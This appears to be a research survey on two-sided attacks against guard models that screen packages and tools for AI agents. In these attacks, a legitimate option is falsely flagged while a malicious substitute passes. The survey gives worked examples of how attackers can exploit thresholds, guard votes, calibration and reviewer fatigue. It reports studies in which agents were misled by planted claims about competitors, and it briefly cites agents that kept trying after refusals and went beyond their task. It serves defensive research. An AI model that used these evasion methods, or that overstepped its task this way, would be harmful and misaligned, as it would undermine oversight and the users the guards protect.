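The test with identical prompts showed that the number of safeguards can be a poor measure of protection. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 attack prompts. Four other safeguards blocked 0, 0, 7 and 30, so they gave almost no protection against these prompts. The remaining two change how Vicuna answers prompts instead of blocking them.

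Estimates based on the separate parts were also too optimistic about the assembled system:

| Result | Estimated from the parts | Measured on the assembled system |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, six safeguards without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that combining the safeguards, some of which change the prompt or Vicuna's instructions, caused the system to refuse 23 of 100 harmless prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. Such a system might flag the target without the attacker doing anything.

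The results also depended heavily on the attack. One method succeeded in 3% of attempts against the guard model, while another succeeded in 19%, even though it tried about one-thirtieth as many prompts. Operators who measure diversity under one attack therefore can't assume it will be the same under another.

These experiments used harmful requests to a chat model, not listings that an agent chooses from, and measured false refusals only when there was no attack. They included only one guard model, so they don't directly show how two guards fail together. The attack succeeded too rarely on a second chat model, Llama 2, to compare pairs usefully.

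If an operator blocks an item only when both Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 2 flag it, the text prepared by Zhang and colleagues would still get about 65% of safe prompts blocked, judging by the transfer results. With GPT-4o in place of Llama Guard 2, it would get at most 0.7% blocked. An unrelated second guard can protect the target much better than a related one, but requiring both guards to agree also makes it easier for the substitute to pass.

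## Why moving a shared threshold does not solve both problems

Raising a guard's threshold makes it block fewer sound packages but lets more malicious ones through, and lowering it does the opposite. A two-sided attack needs the guard to make both errors, so changing the threshold may add exactly as much effort to one half of the attack as it removes from the other. The simple model below shows when this happens. Nobody appears to have tested the model on real guards.

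### How the threshold cancels out

As before, s(x) is the guard's score for an item, t is the threshold and T₀ is the target as its makers published it. Let S₀ be the substitute as plainly described, before the attacker disguises it. The attacker has to raise the target's score by at least t − s(T₀) and lower the substitute's by slightly more than s(S₀) − t. Together these come to

(t − s(T₀)) + (s(S₀) − t) = s(S₀) − s(T₀).

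The threshold drops out. Only the gap between the two original scores remains, which in the converter example is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75.

| Threshold | Target must rise by | Substitute must fall by | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

To make the attack harder at every threshold, the operator needs a guard that scores honest and harmful packages further apart. If a better guard scored the target at 0.05 and the substitute at 0.95, the attacker would have to shift the two scores by a total of 0.90.

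The gap can also be negative. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless text that was hard to classify. No threshold brought their false-alarm rate on the harmless text from outside sources down to 10% while keeping overall performance high. The strongest detector gave high scores, not borderline ones, to the harmless texts it still flagged. The paper's tentative explanation is the sensitivity to certain words that Li and Liu found in several guards. Suppose an honest security tool scores 0.95 for this reason and the substitute scores 0.85. A threshold of 0.90 would then flag the tool and pass the substitute, even without an attack.

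Guards can be as confident when they miss an attack as when they catch one, and a slightly lower threshold would do little about misses that score far below it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested planted instructions on two models that had no defence apart from a detector. About 41% of the instructions hijacked one model and 43% hijacked the other, and those the detector missed worked about as often as those it caught.

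### When the conditions don't hold

The cancellation depends on four conditions: the target starts below the threshold, the substitute starts at or above it, the guard uses the same threshold for both, and a unit of movement costs the attacker the same in both halves. (A stricter threshold for replacements, which the next section discusses, would break the third condition.)

The fourth condition is probably the least realistic, because the attacker controls all of the substitute and usually only a little of what surrounds the target. If moving the target costs a per unit and moving the substitute costs b, the total is

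a(t − s(T₀)) + b(s(S₀) − t).

Raising the threshold by one unit changes this total by a − b. With a = 3 and b = 1, the total rises from 1.55 at a threshold of 0.50 to 1.95 at 0.70, so the two-sided attack becomes harder. But getting only the substitute past the guard becomes easier, since it takes 0.35 at the lower threshold and 0.15 at the higher one. Some attackers would then stop trying to get the target flagged and settle for plain evasion. Under the agent preferences assumed earlier, switching would reduce the substitute's chance of being chosen from 0.375 to 0.15, but it would take less than a tenth of the effort.

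If a is smaller than b, the effect reverses. This could happen when the attacker has a copy of the guard and an easy place to add text next to the target. A lower threshold would then make the whole attack harder, but it would also make false flags easier to cause for anyone who only wants to harm a competitor.

When the substitute already passes, only the first term remains. This applies to a lawful but worse product, and to a package that hides its harm in code the guard doesn't read. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 then increases the attacker's work from 0.40 to 0.60. A substitute that already passes may be the most common case, because malicious skills often hide their harm. A higher threshold helps defend against this attack, but it also lets through more of the openly harmful packages that other people publish. If the guard already flags the target, only the second term remains,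 and a lower threshold makes the attack harder.

An attacker may instead face a fixed limit on how far each score can move. Suppose one review can raise the target's score from 0.10 to at most 0.55, and rewording can lower the substitute's from 0.85 to no less than 0.25. The attack then works only at thresholds above 0.25 and up to 0.55. Moving the threshold outside that range would stop the two-sided attack but make one half of it easy. At 0.70 the attacker can't get the target flagged, but the substitute needs to fall by only a little over 0.15 to pass. At 0.20 the substitute can't pass, but the target needs to rise by only 0.10 to be flagged. An operator would also have to know the attacker's limits, which nobody seems to have measured for any guard.

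### Letting several guards vote

An operator can also use several guards and choose how many must flag an item before it counts as flagged. Suppose an attacker has prepared for the first of three guards. That guard flags the target with probability 0.83, and each of the other two flags it with probability 0.04, roughly the highest transfer rate that Shi and colleagues found for photographs altered to fool Llama Guard 3 Vision. The substitute's pass rates, which are invented, are 0.9 for the first guard and 0.5 for each of the others. Suppose also that all the verdicts are independent.

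| An item counts as flagged if | Target flagged | Substitute passes | Both | Agent picks the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first guard flags it (no vote) | 0.830 | 0.900 | 0.747 | 0.303 |
| Any guard flags it | 0.843 | 0.225 | 0.190 | 0.076 |
| At least two guards flag it | 0.065 | 0.700 | 0.046 | 0.115 |
| All three guards flag it | 0.001 | 0.975 | 0.001 | 0.147 |

For example, a majority flags the target if the first guard and at least one other flag it, or if the other two flag it without the first, which has probability 0.83 × (1 − 0.96²) + 0.17 × 0.04² = 0.065. The last column assumes that nothing flags the third converter and uses the preferences from the earlier example. If the substitute passes, the agent picks it with probability 0.375 when a flag has blocked the target and 0.15 otherwise. For the majority rule this gives 0.70 × (0.065 × 0.375 + 0.935 × 0.15) = 0.115.

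Requiring more guards to agree before an option is flagged makes it harder to get the target flagged, but it also makes it easier for the substitute to pass. When all three must agree, the two-sided attack almost never succeeds, but the substitute passes 97.5% of the time. The agent ends up with the substitute about twice as often as when one flag is enough, even though the two-sided attack succeeds far more often under the one-flag rule. An operator who measured only how often the two-sided attack succeeds would choose to require unanimity, which protects users least of the three voting rules.

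But if any guard can block an item, the target's makers would lose 84% of these agents, and ordinary false alarms would increase. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes, for a similar rule, that if K independent monitors each respond with probability p, at least one responds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For three independent guards with a false-alarm rate of 5% each, the combined rate is 14.3%.

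A vote is useful mainly because the operator doesn't know which guard the attacker prepared for. If the operator did know, replacing that guard would be better than holding a vote. Either of the other two guards on its own would flag the target 4% of the time, and the agent would pick the substitute with probability 0.08.

Experiments with detectors show the same trade-off. *WAInjectBench* (2025), which tests detectors for web agents, notes that majority voting reduces the risk of false positives but also catches fewer attacks, because more detectors have to agree. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested combinations of up to seven spam detectors on disguised spam. The most robust rule let a minority of detectors flag a message. When all seven had to agree, accuracy fell as low as 5.1% against one kind of disguise and 5.9% against another. These figures are for spam only, so they measure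 how often spam, the equivalent of the substitute, gets through, but not how often honest messages would be blocked.

### How much independence to expect

The voting figures depend on the guards making unrelated mistakes, and some evidence suggests that ordinary mistakes are fairly separate. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) used several language models to look for signs of intrusion in computer records. In one comparison, only one of the models' 37 distinct false alarms came from two models, and none came from three or more. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) likewise found that prompt-injection detectors struggled with some of the same types of text, but not always with the same items.

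*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion than its evidence supports. The paper tested four models that judge safety, looking for items where a judge's verdict changed after a change that should not have mattered. For every pair of judges, both verdicts changed on less than 20% of the items where at least one did. The paper treats this as approximate independence. But if two judges each changed their verdict on 10% of items independently, the overlap by this measure would be only about 5%, so a figure just below 20% could still mean that their errors are clearly related.

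Adding more guards doesn't remove errors that they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a majority vote among equally accurate models whose errors partly depend on a common factor. With accuracy A and a correlation of ρ in the quantities behind the errors, the vote's error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − A) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 90% of the time and ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would be wrong about 3.5% of the time. An attacker could look for items in that remainder.

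An attacker can also prepare for all three guards at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that defences that withstood a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimised against the deployed system. In the example, suppose every guard now flags the target with probability 0.83 and passes the substitute with probability 0.9.

| An item counts as flagged if | Both halves, attacker prepared for one guard | Both halves, attacker prepared for all three |
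|---|---|---|
| Any guard flags it | 0.190 | 0.725 |
| At least two guards flag it | 0.046 | 0.897 |
| All three guards flag it | 0.001 | 0.571 |

The majority rule is now worse than the first guard alone, which gave 0.747. A majority vote makes the likelier result even more likely, so it helps the attacker once each guard is more likely than not to make the desired mistake. These figures are close to a worst case, since an input that has to fool three guards will probably fool each one less often than an input made for that guard alone. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) proves that the chance of a false alarm shrinks exponentially as more detectors vote, if the share that must agree is higher than each detector's error rate. In its example, half must agree and each detector is wrong 10% of the time. A prepared input that fools each detector 83% of the time doesn't meet that condition.

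### Setting the threshold from a false-alarm rate

Instead of picking a threshold directly, an operator can decide how many false alarms are acceptable and calculate the threshold from examples. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this for a monitor that checks a model's output while the model is still writing it. Their score measures safety, so their monitor raises an alarm when the score is too low. With the direction reversed to match the guards described here, the method has three steps:

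1. Collect examples from the same source as the traffic the monitor will check, and label them as safe or unsafe.
2. Score the n safe examples and count how many, k, each possible threshold would flag.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the accepted false-alarm rate.

With 99 safe examples and an accepted rate of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them, since (4 + 1) / 100 = 0.05. The 1 added to both the number flagged and the total corrects for the limited number of examples. The 5% limit holds on average over the sets of examples the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for a chosen share of such sets, such as 95%, but it needs more examples and usually catches less.

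In tests on mathematical answers and harmful conversations, both versions kept false alarms under control. They caught nearly all unsafe outputs when a classifier trained for the task supplied the scores, but fewer than 80% when Llama Guard scored conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The method can limit missed detections instead of false alarms, but when Schirmer and colleagues set that limit low, the false-alarm rate was high. With a single threshold, the operator can set one of the two rates but must accept the resulting value of the other.

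*CURA* (2026) illustrates how limiting false alarms reduces detection. Its monitor for agents that operate a computer detected 28%, 42% and 61% of the runs it was meant to catch at accepted false-alarm rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, respectively. If a guard for packages performed similarly, a 5% limit on false alarms would let about 72% of harmful packages through.

An operator may also have too few examples to set a reliable threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that an operator who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 independent safe cases. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among 59 cases, the chance that more than 5% of future safe cases will exceed it is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. With 58 cases, the chance is slightly over 5%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 suitable cases, so the procedure did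 not set a threshold.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the operator counts each check or each task as one case. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per check and checks a harmless task ten times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, provided the checks are independent. An agent's guard may examine the same package in the search results, in the request to install it and when the agent retries. A rate calibrated for single checks would greatly understate how often a flag interrupts the whole task.

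### Traffic that differs from the examples

The method requires exchangeability, which roughly means that a new item could swap places with any of the calibration examples without changing the probabilities. Moving a guard to a different kind of traffic can break this requirement even without an attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on one agent benchmark and 66.9% on another. An operator who calibrated it on web pages would see about 60 times the expected false-alarm rate on the first benchmark.

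Gao found a smaller mismatch even when the calibration and test tasks came from the same benchmark, AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The monitors predicted whether the agent would follow those instructions. Thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. For the monitor at 18.7%, a rate that high would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. Nobody had tried to mislead the monitors themselves, so this difference came from the tasks.

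An average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between groups. At the 5% setting, one monitor raised only two false alarms in 75 cases, both in tasks that used the messaging service Slack, where the false-alarm rate was 14.3%. Two alarms are too few to prove much about Slack, but they show how a monitor can meet its overall limit while interrupting one group of users several times more often than average.

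### Why the guarantee doesn't cover chosen inputs

An attacker breaks exchangeability on purpose. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that even changes too small for people to notice can make an input unlike the calibration data. The guarantee limits how often the guard flags items that arrive in the ordinary way, but a two-sided attacker picks one item and changes it until the guard flags it. If the guard screens 10,000 harmless packages and an attacker gets one more of them flagged every time, the false-alarm rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so the operator's limit still holds even though the targeted package loses all its users.

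Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured a similar effect in question answering. They used conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. They calibrated it on four open models answering alone, then showed the models a fabricated conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. The questions were the same, but the sets contained the correct answer only 74% of the time.

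Hu and Su then let the attacker choose which questions to attack. The attacker didn't know the correct answers, but could query the system and pick the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident. The rate for those questions fell by 40.3 points, from 92.2% to 51.9%, while the rate for all questions fell from 90.1% to 86.0%. Attacking a random 10% lowered the rate for the attacked questions by 14.3 points, about a third as much as attacking the least confident 10%.

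The experiment involved no guard, but the fabricated conversation resembles a planted review. Averaging the four models' probabilities didn't solve the problem, because all four models read the same conversation and their probabilities shifted in the same direction. Guards that read the same planted review might also shift together.

Some monitors adjust their threshold continually, which lets them keep to their false-alarm limit even when traffic changes. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule of this kind. After each item, the new threshold is

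t + η(e − α),

where e is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if not, α is the desired alarm rate and η sets the size of the adjustment. An alarm raises the threshold and a quiet step lowers it slightly. As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate approaches α for any sequence of scores, including one that an attacker has chosen.

Atarmla objects that this guarantee follows from the rule's arithmetic, whether or not the alarms are correct. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0095. If harmless items caused 37 alarms in a row, the threshold would rise from 0.50 to just above 0.85, and the substitute in the converter example would pass without any disguise. The items would need scores high enough to keep exceeding the rising threshold, and steps without an alarm would slowly lower it. Even so, under this rule, false flags on some packages make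 it easier for others to pass.

A guarantee can cover inputs that an attacker chooses if the operator specifies in advance how far the attacker can change them. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) calibrate a check on whether a small change to an input could have altered a classifier's answer. They allow for the worst change within a defined set, such as all changes to a picture up to a certain size. Their guarantee limits only how often, on average over inputs, the check approves an answer that an attacker has changed. It doesn't protect any particular input or group, and a two-sided attacker targets one particular product.

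Applying the same idea to false flags would bring back the original trade-off. Suppose a planted review can add up to 0.45 to any package's score. To avoid flagging an honest package that scores 0.10, the operator would need a threshold above 0.55. To protect one that scores 0.40 because its manual discusses system settings, the operator would need a threshold above 0.85, and the substitute would then pass even with a plain description.

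## Designing and testing a guard against both errors

Moving one threshold can't stop both errors, so a defence has to treat the target and the substitute differently. It can change what happens after a flag, which text counts against an option, or how much evidence an option needs before the agent may use it.

| Measure | What it hinders | Main cost to honest users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
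| Asking a person about a flag on the leading option | The benefit of flagging the target | Interruptions | Untested against this attack |
| A stricter threshold for replacements | The substitute's pass | Honest runners-up lose their place | Untested |
| Scoring other people's text separately | The flag on the target | Genuine warnings count for less | Related tests only |
| Checking who may make which claim | False claims about the target | Some true warnings disappear | Tested on agents, not guards |
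| Examining what a tool does | The substitute's pass | Restrictions on useful tools | One small test |
| An unrelated second guard | The flag on the target | More cost and delay | Transfer results only |
| A model that predicts the guard's errors | Possibly both halves | Many decisions need another check | Tested, but not against an attacker who targets it |

### Asking a person about a flag on the leading option

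The leading option is the one the agent would choose if the guard flagged nothing. When the guard blocks it, the system could pause and ask a person whether the flag is right, instead of letting the agent move on to a substitute.

Suppose the guard checks requests to install, the agent always switches after a block, and the reviewer clears a falsely flagged target with probability c. With the preferences from the running example, the substitute's chance is then

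0.15 + 0.225(1 − c).

If the reviewer clears the flagged target 80% of the time, the substitute wins with probability 0.195, compared with 0.375 without a review. A review can't lower this probability below 0.15, because a substitute that passes the guard sometimes wins even when the target isn't flagged.

The leading option is easy to identify when the guard checks requests, because the agent has just named it. If the guard screens listings first, the software would have to estimate the flagged option's rank from other data, such as download counts.

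Having a person review only flags on the leading option reduces the number of questions they get. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day with ten harmless candidates each, and the guard falsely flags 5% of candidates. The reviewer would get 50 questions a day, instead of the 500 they would get if they reviewed every flag.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a reviewer gets too many questions. In the model, the reviewer handles C questions perfectly and then gets worse, so that reliability at question number ℓ is

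max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of C = 50, the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five from the 90th question on. Turan applied the formula with this capacity to 125 actions by a coding agent, most chosen to be hard to judge. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it sent 72% of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed formula and isn't evidence about real people.

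An attacker could also overload the reviewer on purpose. In another simulation, Turan hid one malicious action among harmless ones, with a reviewer who could handle 25 questions. A guard that referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that referred 26% didn't let it through until after about 100 harmless actions. A two-sided attacker could do something similar by causing false flags on many popular packages before the one that matters.

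Evidence about real reviewers is consistent with this but doesn't establish how fast they tire. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for agent-written code was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The code changes hadn't become smaller, and approvals of human-written code fell over the same period. The extra approvals may have been justified, though, if the reviewers had learned what the agents do well.

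In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task for users who had written their own permission rules, and the users had approved 133 of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files.

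The content of an approval prompt matters as much as its frequency. A tired reviewer who always clicks "yes" will restore the target if asked whether to install the flagged package anyway, but will complete the attack if asked whether to install the replacement. However, asking about the flagged package means the same reviewer will also approve it when it really is malicious. A better prompt would probably show both packages, why the guard flagged one of them, and whether that one had passed before. Nobody seems to have compared such prompts for false flags.

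A refusal also needs to hold for more than one request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes no fixed rule for this, but describes an interviewee whose agent continued with another approach after several refusals, and who couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit. Some products already offer a response between a warning and a block. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that administrators of Cursor, a coding tool, can choose among "allow", "warn", "require step-up" and "deny".

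### A stricter threshold for the replacement

When the guard flags the leading option, the system could apply a lower threshold, u, to whatever replaces it. This breaks the cancellation in the earlier model, where one threshold applied to both packages. The attacker now has to shift the two scores by a total of

(t − s(T₀)) + (s(S₀) − u) = s(S₀) − s(T₀) + (t − u).

The extra term, t − u, is the difference between the ordinary threshold and the stricter one. In the running example, t is 0.50, the target starts at 0.10, the substitute at 0.85 and the third option at 0.20.

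| Threshold for replacements | Substitute must fall by more than | Total shift | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no special rule) | 0.35 | 0.75 | Passes |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.95 | Passes |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Passes |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.10 | Blocked |

Suppose, as before, that the attacker can raise the target's score to at most 0.55 and lower the substitute's to no less than 0.25. With a replacement threshold of 0.25, the attacker can still get the target flagged, but the substitute then fails the stricter check. The attacker is worse off than if they had left the target alone, when the substitute would have had a 0.15 chance.

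The attacker's simplest response is therefore to leave the target alone and only try to get the substitute past the guard. A substitute with harmful behavior hidden in its code is a bigger problem. If its listing scores 0.10, it passes at every threshold in the table, and the stricter rule can even help it. For example, if the legitimate third option scored 0.35 instead of 0.20, a replacement threshold of 0.30 would block that option and leave the substitute as the only package. The substitute's chance of being chosen would then rise from 0.375 to 1.

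An attacker could also cause that situation. The third option scores 0.20, and they would normally have to raise that to 0.50 to get it flagged, but with a replacement threshold of 0.30 they only have to raise it to 0.30. The system should therefore stop or ask a person when the stricter rule leaves only one replacement.

Under this rule, an honest runner-up that scores 0.35 would lose users whenever the guard flagged the leader, although nothing about the runner-up had changed. Security and administration tools would be harmed most, because their manuals often contain words that trigger guards. An operator could reduce the harm by keeping the ordinary threshold for replacements and requiring different evidence, such as a code inspection. These points are inferred from the model, and nobody appears to have tested a separate threshold for replacements.

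### Scoring other people's text separately

A guard that checks a package's description and its reviews as one item can flag the package because of something a stranger wrote. Checking the publisher's text and each review separately should make it harder to get a legitimate package flagged. The software would remove a flagged review without affecting the package.

The best evidence that mixing sources matters comes from tests with harmless text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added Wikipedia passages to users' queries, as systems do when they look up background information for a model, and compared five guards' verdicts with and without the passages.

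| Queries | Verdicts that changed | Share of changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6,795 harmful queries | 10.9% | 72% |
| 1,569 safe queries that resemble harmful ones | About 14% | 33% |

Multiplying the two averages suggests that the guards' verdicts changed from right to wrong on roughly 5% of the safe queries, each a new false flag. The passages corrected about twice as many false flags as they caused. On harmful queries, the passages mostly made the guards miss content they had caught before. Harmless surrounding text therefore seems to make guards more lenient overall, which would help a substitute pass more often than it would get a legitimate option flagged. A rival who writes that text deliberately would aim for the less common result, a false flag on the legitimate option.

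Telling the guard to ignore the passages wasn't enough. The new instructions reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five guards when they checked queries, but for four of the five, they increased the share of changes that were wrong. Setting GPT-oss-120B to reason for longer reduced changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on answers. Limiting outside text would not help much either, because a single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. These results favour separating the text in software, although She and colleagues didn't test that.

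Separate scoring gives genuine warnings less weight. If ten customers report that a package steals passwords, the guard should probably not ignore them. The system could pass such reports to a person or a security team instead of adding them to the package's score. An attacker could respond to separate scoring by getting text into material that counts as the publisher's own, for example through a contribution to the README. Separate scoring also does not protect against altered photographs that the publisher has adopted.

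### Checking who may make which claim

An attacker can also discredit the target in the substitute's own listing, where separating reviews from descriptions makes no difference. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this with pairs of software packages. The attacker's listing made one false claim about the target, for example that its developers had stopped work on it. The listing contained no instruction to the agent, and the attacker published it under a genuine account.

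The test had 72 cases, made from 24 pairs of packages in four programming ecosystems. Each pair appeared three times, with the listings' factual fields favouring the honest package by a narrow, medium or wide margin. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 72 cases and gpt-oss-120b in 59, for a total of 131 out of 144. In a slightly larger version of the test, neither model ever chose the attacker's package when the false sentence was absent.

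This experiment is evidence about the pick condition, but it isn't a full two-sided attack because no guard flags the target. It also shows that an attacker may have little need for a false flag when an agent believes claims about competitors.

A valid digital signature barely helped. The attack still worked in 69 of 72 cases with one attached, and in half of its replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. A signature proves who published a package but doesn't verify what the publisher writes about other people's packages.

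Louck and colleagues argue that existing defences miss the attack because each checks something that is in order. The text comes from a legitimate source, it is the kind of evidence that should influence the choice, and installing a package is what the user asked for. They propose to check standing instead, meaning whether the person who makes a claim is entitled to make it. The check has two steps:

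1. A language model reads a listing and identifies each claim and the package it is about.
2. A fixed rule accepts the claim if the publisher owns that package, or if the platform has authorised the publisher to make that kind of claim. It rejects all others.

The check works without establishing whether the claim is true. A registry may have no way to find out whether a rival has stopped work on a package, but it has a record of who published each listing.

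They first tried cheaper alternatives on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

| What the agent received | Attacks that still worked (of 72) | Honest selections changed |
|---|---|---|
| Each description labelled with its publisher's name | 72 | 6.2% |
| The same labels and a general warning | 51 | 9.3% |
| A disclaimer around the suspicious sentence | 3 | 2.8% |
| The suspicious sentence removed | 0 | 2.6% |

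With labels alone, the model repeated that the claim came from the other package's publisher but still relied on it. The disclaimer worked much better, but in the attacks that still succeeded, the model mistook the disclaimer for an official warning about the honest package. A platform that annotates claims can therefore make them seem official.

The recommended version removes a sentence only where the standing check has found a claim about another listed package. Louck and colleagues compared this version with deleting every description and with two published defences, AttriGuard and CaMeL. AttriGuard tests how much a piece of text influenced the decision, and CaMeL tracks where the values in an action came from.

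| Defence | Successful attacks stopped (of 131) | Honest selections changed or refused (of 348) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing check, then removal of the sentence | 130 | 0 |
| Removal of all descriptions | 131 | 40 |
| AttriGuard | 7 | 24 |
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348 |

The comparison isn't quite fair to AttriGuard and CaMeL, which their developers built to stop other attacks. CaMeL's strict policy refused every task because no package name from a search counted as trusted. The zero in the first row also depends on how rarely honest publishers mention competitors, since the defence removed text from only three of the 348 pairs. In a market where sellers routinely compare their products, the defence would remove much more text.

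The attack's success varied widely across 13 other agents. In this test, the researchers removed the suspicious sentence from every successful attack.

| Agent | Attack succeeded | Still succeeded after removal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 24 | Not applicable |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 72 | 0 of 3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 20 of 72 | 0 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 of 72 | 0 of 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 72 | 0 of 27 |
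| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 of 72 | 4 of 34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40 of 72 | 7 of 40 |
| Command R7B | 45 of 72 | 7 of 45 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 45 of 72 | 0 of 45 |
| Nova Micro | 56 of 72 | 9 of 56 |
| Phi-4 | 59 of 72 | 14 of 59 |
| Mistral Nemo | 63 of 72 | 2 of 63 |
| All | 426 of 840 (50.7%) | 44 of 426 (10.3%) |

Louck and colleagues predicted before the test that the attack would survive removal on at most one of these agents, but it survived on seven. Part of the 10.3% isn't due to the attack. Even with the whole description deleted, agents chose the attacker's package in 28 of the 426 cases. Some of these occurred because Command R7B mistook the older of two dates for the newer. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the part due to the attack at 7.3%.

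The attack's success also depends on whether the agent can check the claim. When the agent had to choose among shop listings by a displayed star rating, the attack changed at most 6.8% of choices. It changed 39 of 75 choices in shopping scenarios from another study by the same three researchers, where no field could contradict the claim. The standing check flagged 89 of the 90 attack texts in those scenarios, but texts written by other people would be a stronger test.

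They also gave an adaptive attacker a description of the check and let it rewrite its claims. The rewritten texts usually got past the check but changed only 6 of 348 decisions (not the same 348 as the honest selections), apparently because they had become too vague to persuade the agent. Another attacker might find wording that is both indirect and persuasive.

The check misses two published attacks. One is the promotion attack by Shi, Yuan and colleagues, in which a tool's document makes claims only about the tool itself. The other plants new criteria for the decision, which aren't claims about any option. The check also handles names poorly, because a short package name can occur inside a longer one. Two models that performed the first step each flagged about 1% of honest pairs, but they agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either flagged.

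The most serious drawback of the check is that it removes true warnings, such as a developer's report that someone else's package contains a dangerous flaw. The platform can authorise security teams to make such claims, but then it has to decide who qualifies. Reviews raise the same difficulty, because nearly all of them are about somebody else's product. A platform that applied the rule to reviews would need to authorise verified buyers, and an attacker could become one by buying the target product.

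Nobody appears to have tested running the check before a guard. If the check removes a false claim about the target before the guard reads the page, it should also prevent some false flags.

### Examining what a tool does

Checks on a tool's claims don't help against a substitute whose listing is accurate but omits that its code also uploads the user's files. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) combines an admission check, which examines a tool before any agent may use it, with a second check that runs each time an agent uses a tool.

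The test covered 16 tools. Eight were harmless, and eight were malicious variants of real tools that kept the original descriptions. One of the variants was a PDF converter that sends the document's contents elsewhere. The admission check collects facts about each tool and applies explicit logical rules to them. Under one rule, a tool may not contact a server that its description doesn't mention.

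| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 |
| Also, calls to the operating system | 5 | 0 |
| Also, effects observed in a test run | 6 | 0 |
| Also, source code | 7 | 2 |

With descriptions alone, the rules did no better than chance. Watching the tools run helped most. With access to the source code, the rules caught one more malicious tool but rejected two harmless ones, including a terminal controller that looked dangerous because of powers it needed. At every level of information, the rules rejected or restricted every harmless tool.

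This measure mainly hinders the substitute, and it can catch hidden harm that a threshold on listing scores can't. But it can also reject the target even without an attack, especially if the target is a powerful tool. A malicious developer could respond by making the tool behave well during the test run and misbehave later. Source code could reveal this, but only if the developer provides it.

The second check compares each action with what the user's task allows. If the task called only for local work, a converter that tried to upload files would fail this check, even after passing every guard. The check classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios along with the rules, so this mostly confirms that the rules work as intended. A version without the rules about combinations of actions wrongly allowed four of the eight scenarios with several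 steps. Like the ARGUS defence discussed earlier, such a check is useful because it doesn't rely on the guard's assessment of the package.

An identity check does less, but it can make retries harder. If a publisher has to verify an identity before listing a package, someone who has lost one account can't easily open ten more. But honest newcomers also face delays and give up some privacy. An attacker could still buy or take over an established account, and a company that sells a lawful but worse product would pass the check anyway.

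### A second guard, or a model that predicts errors

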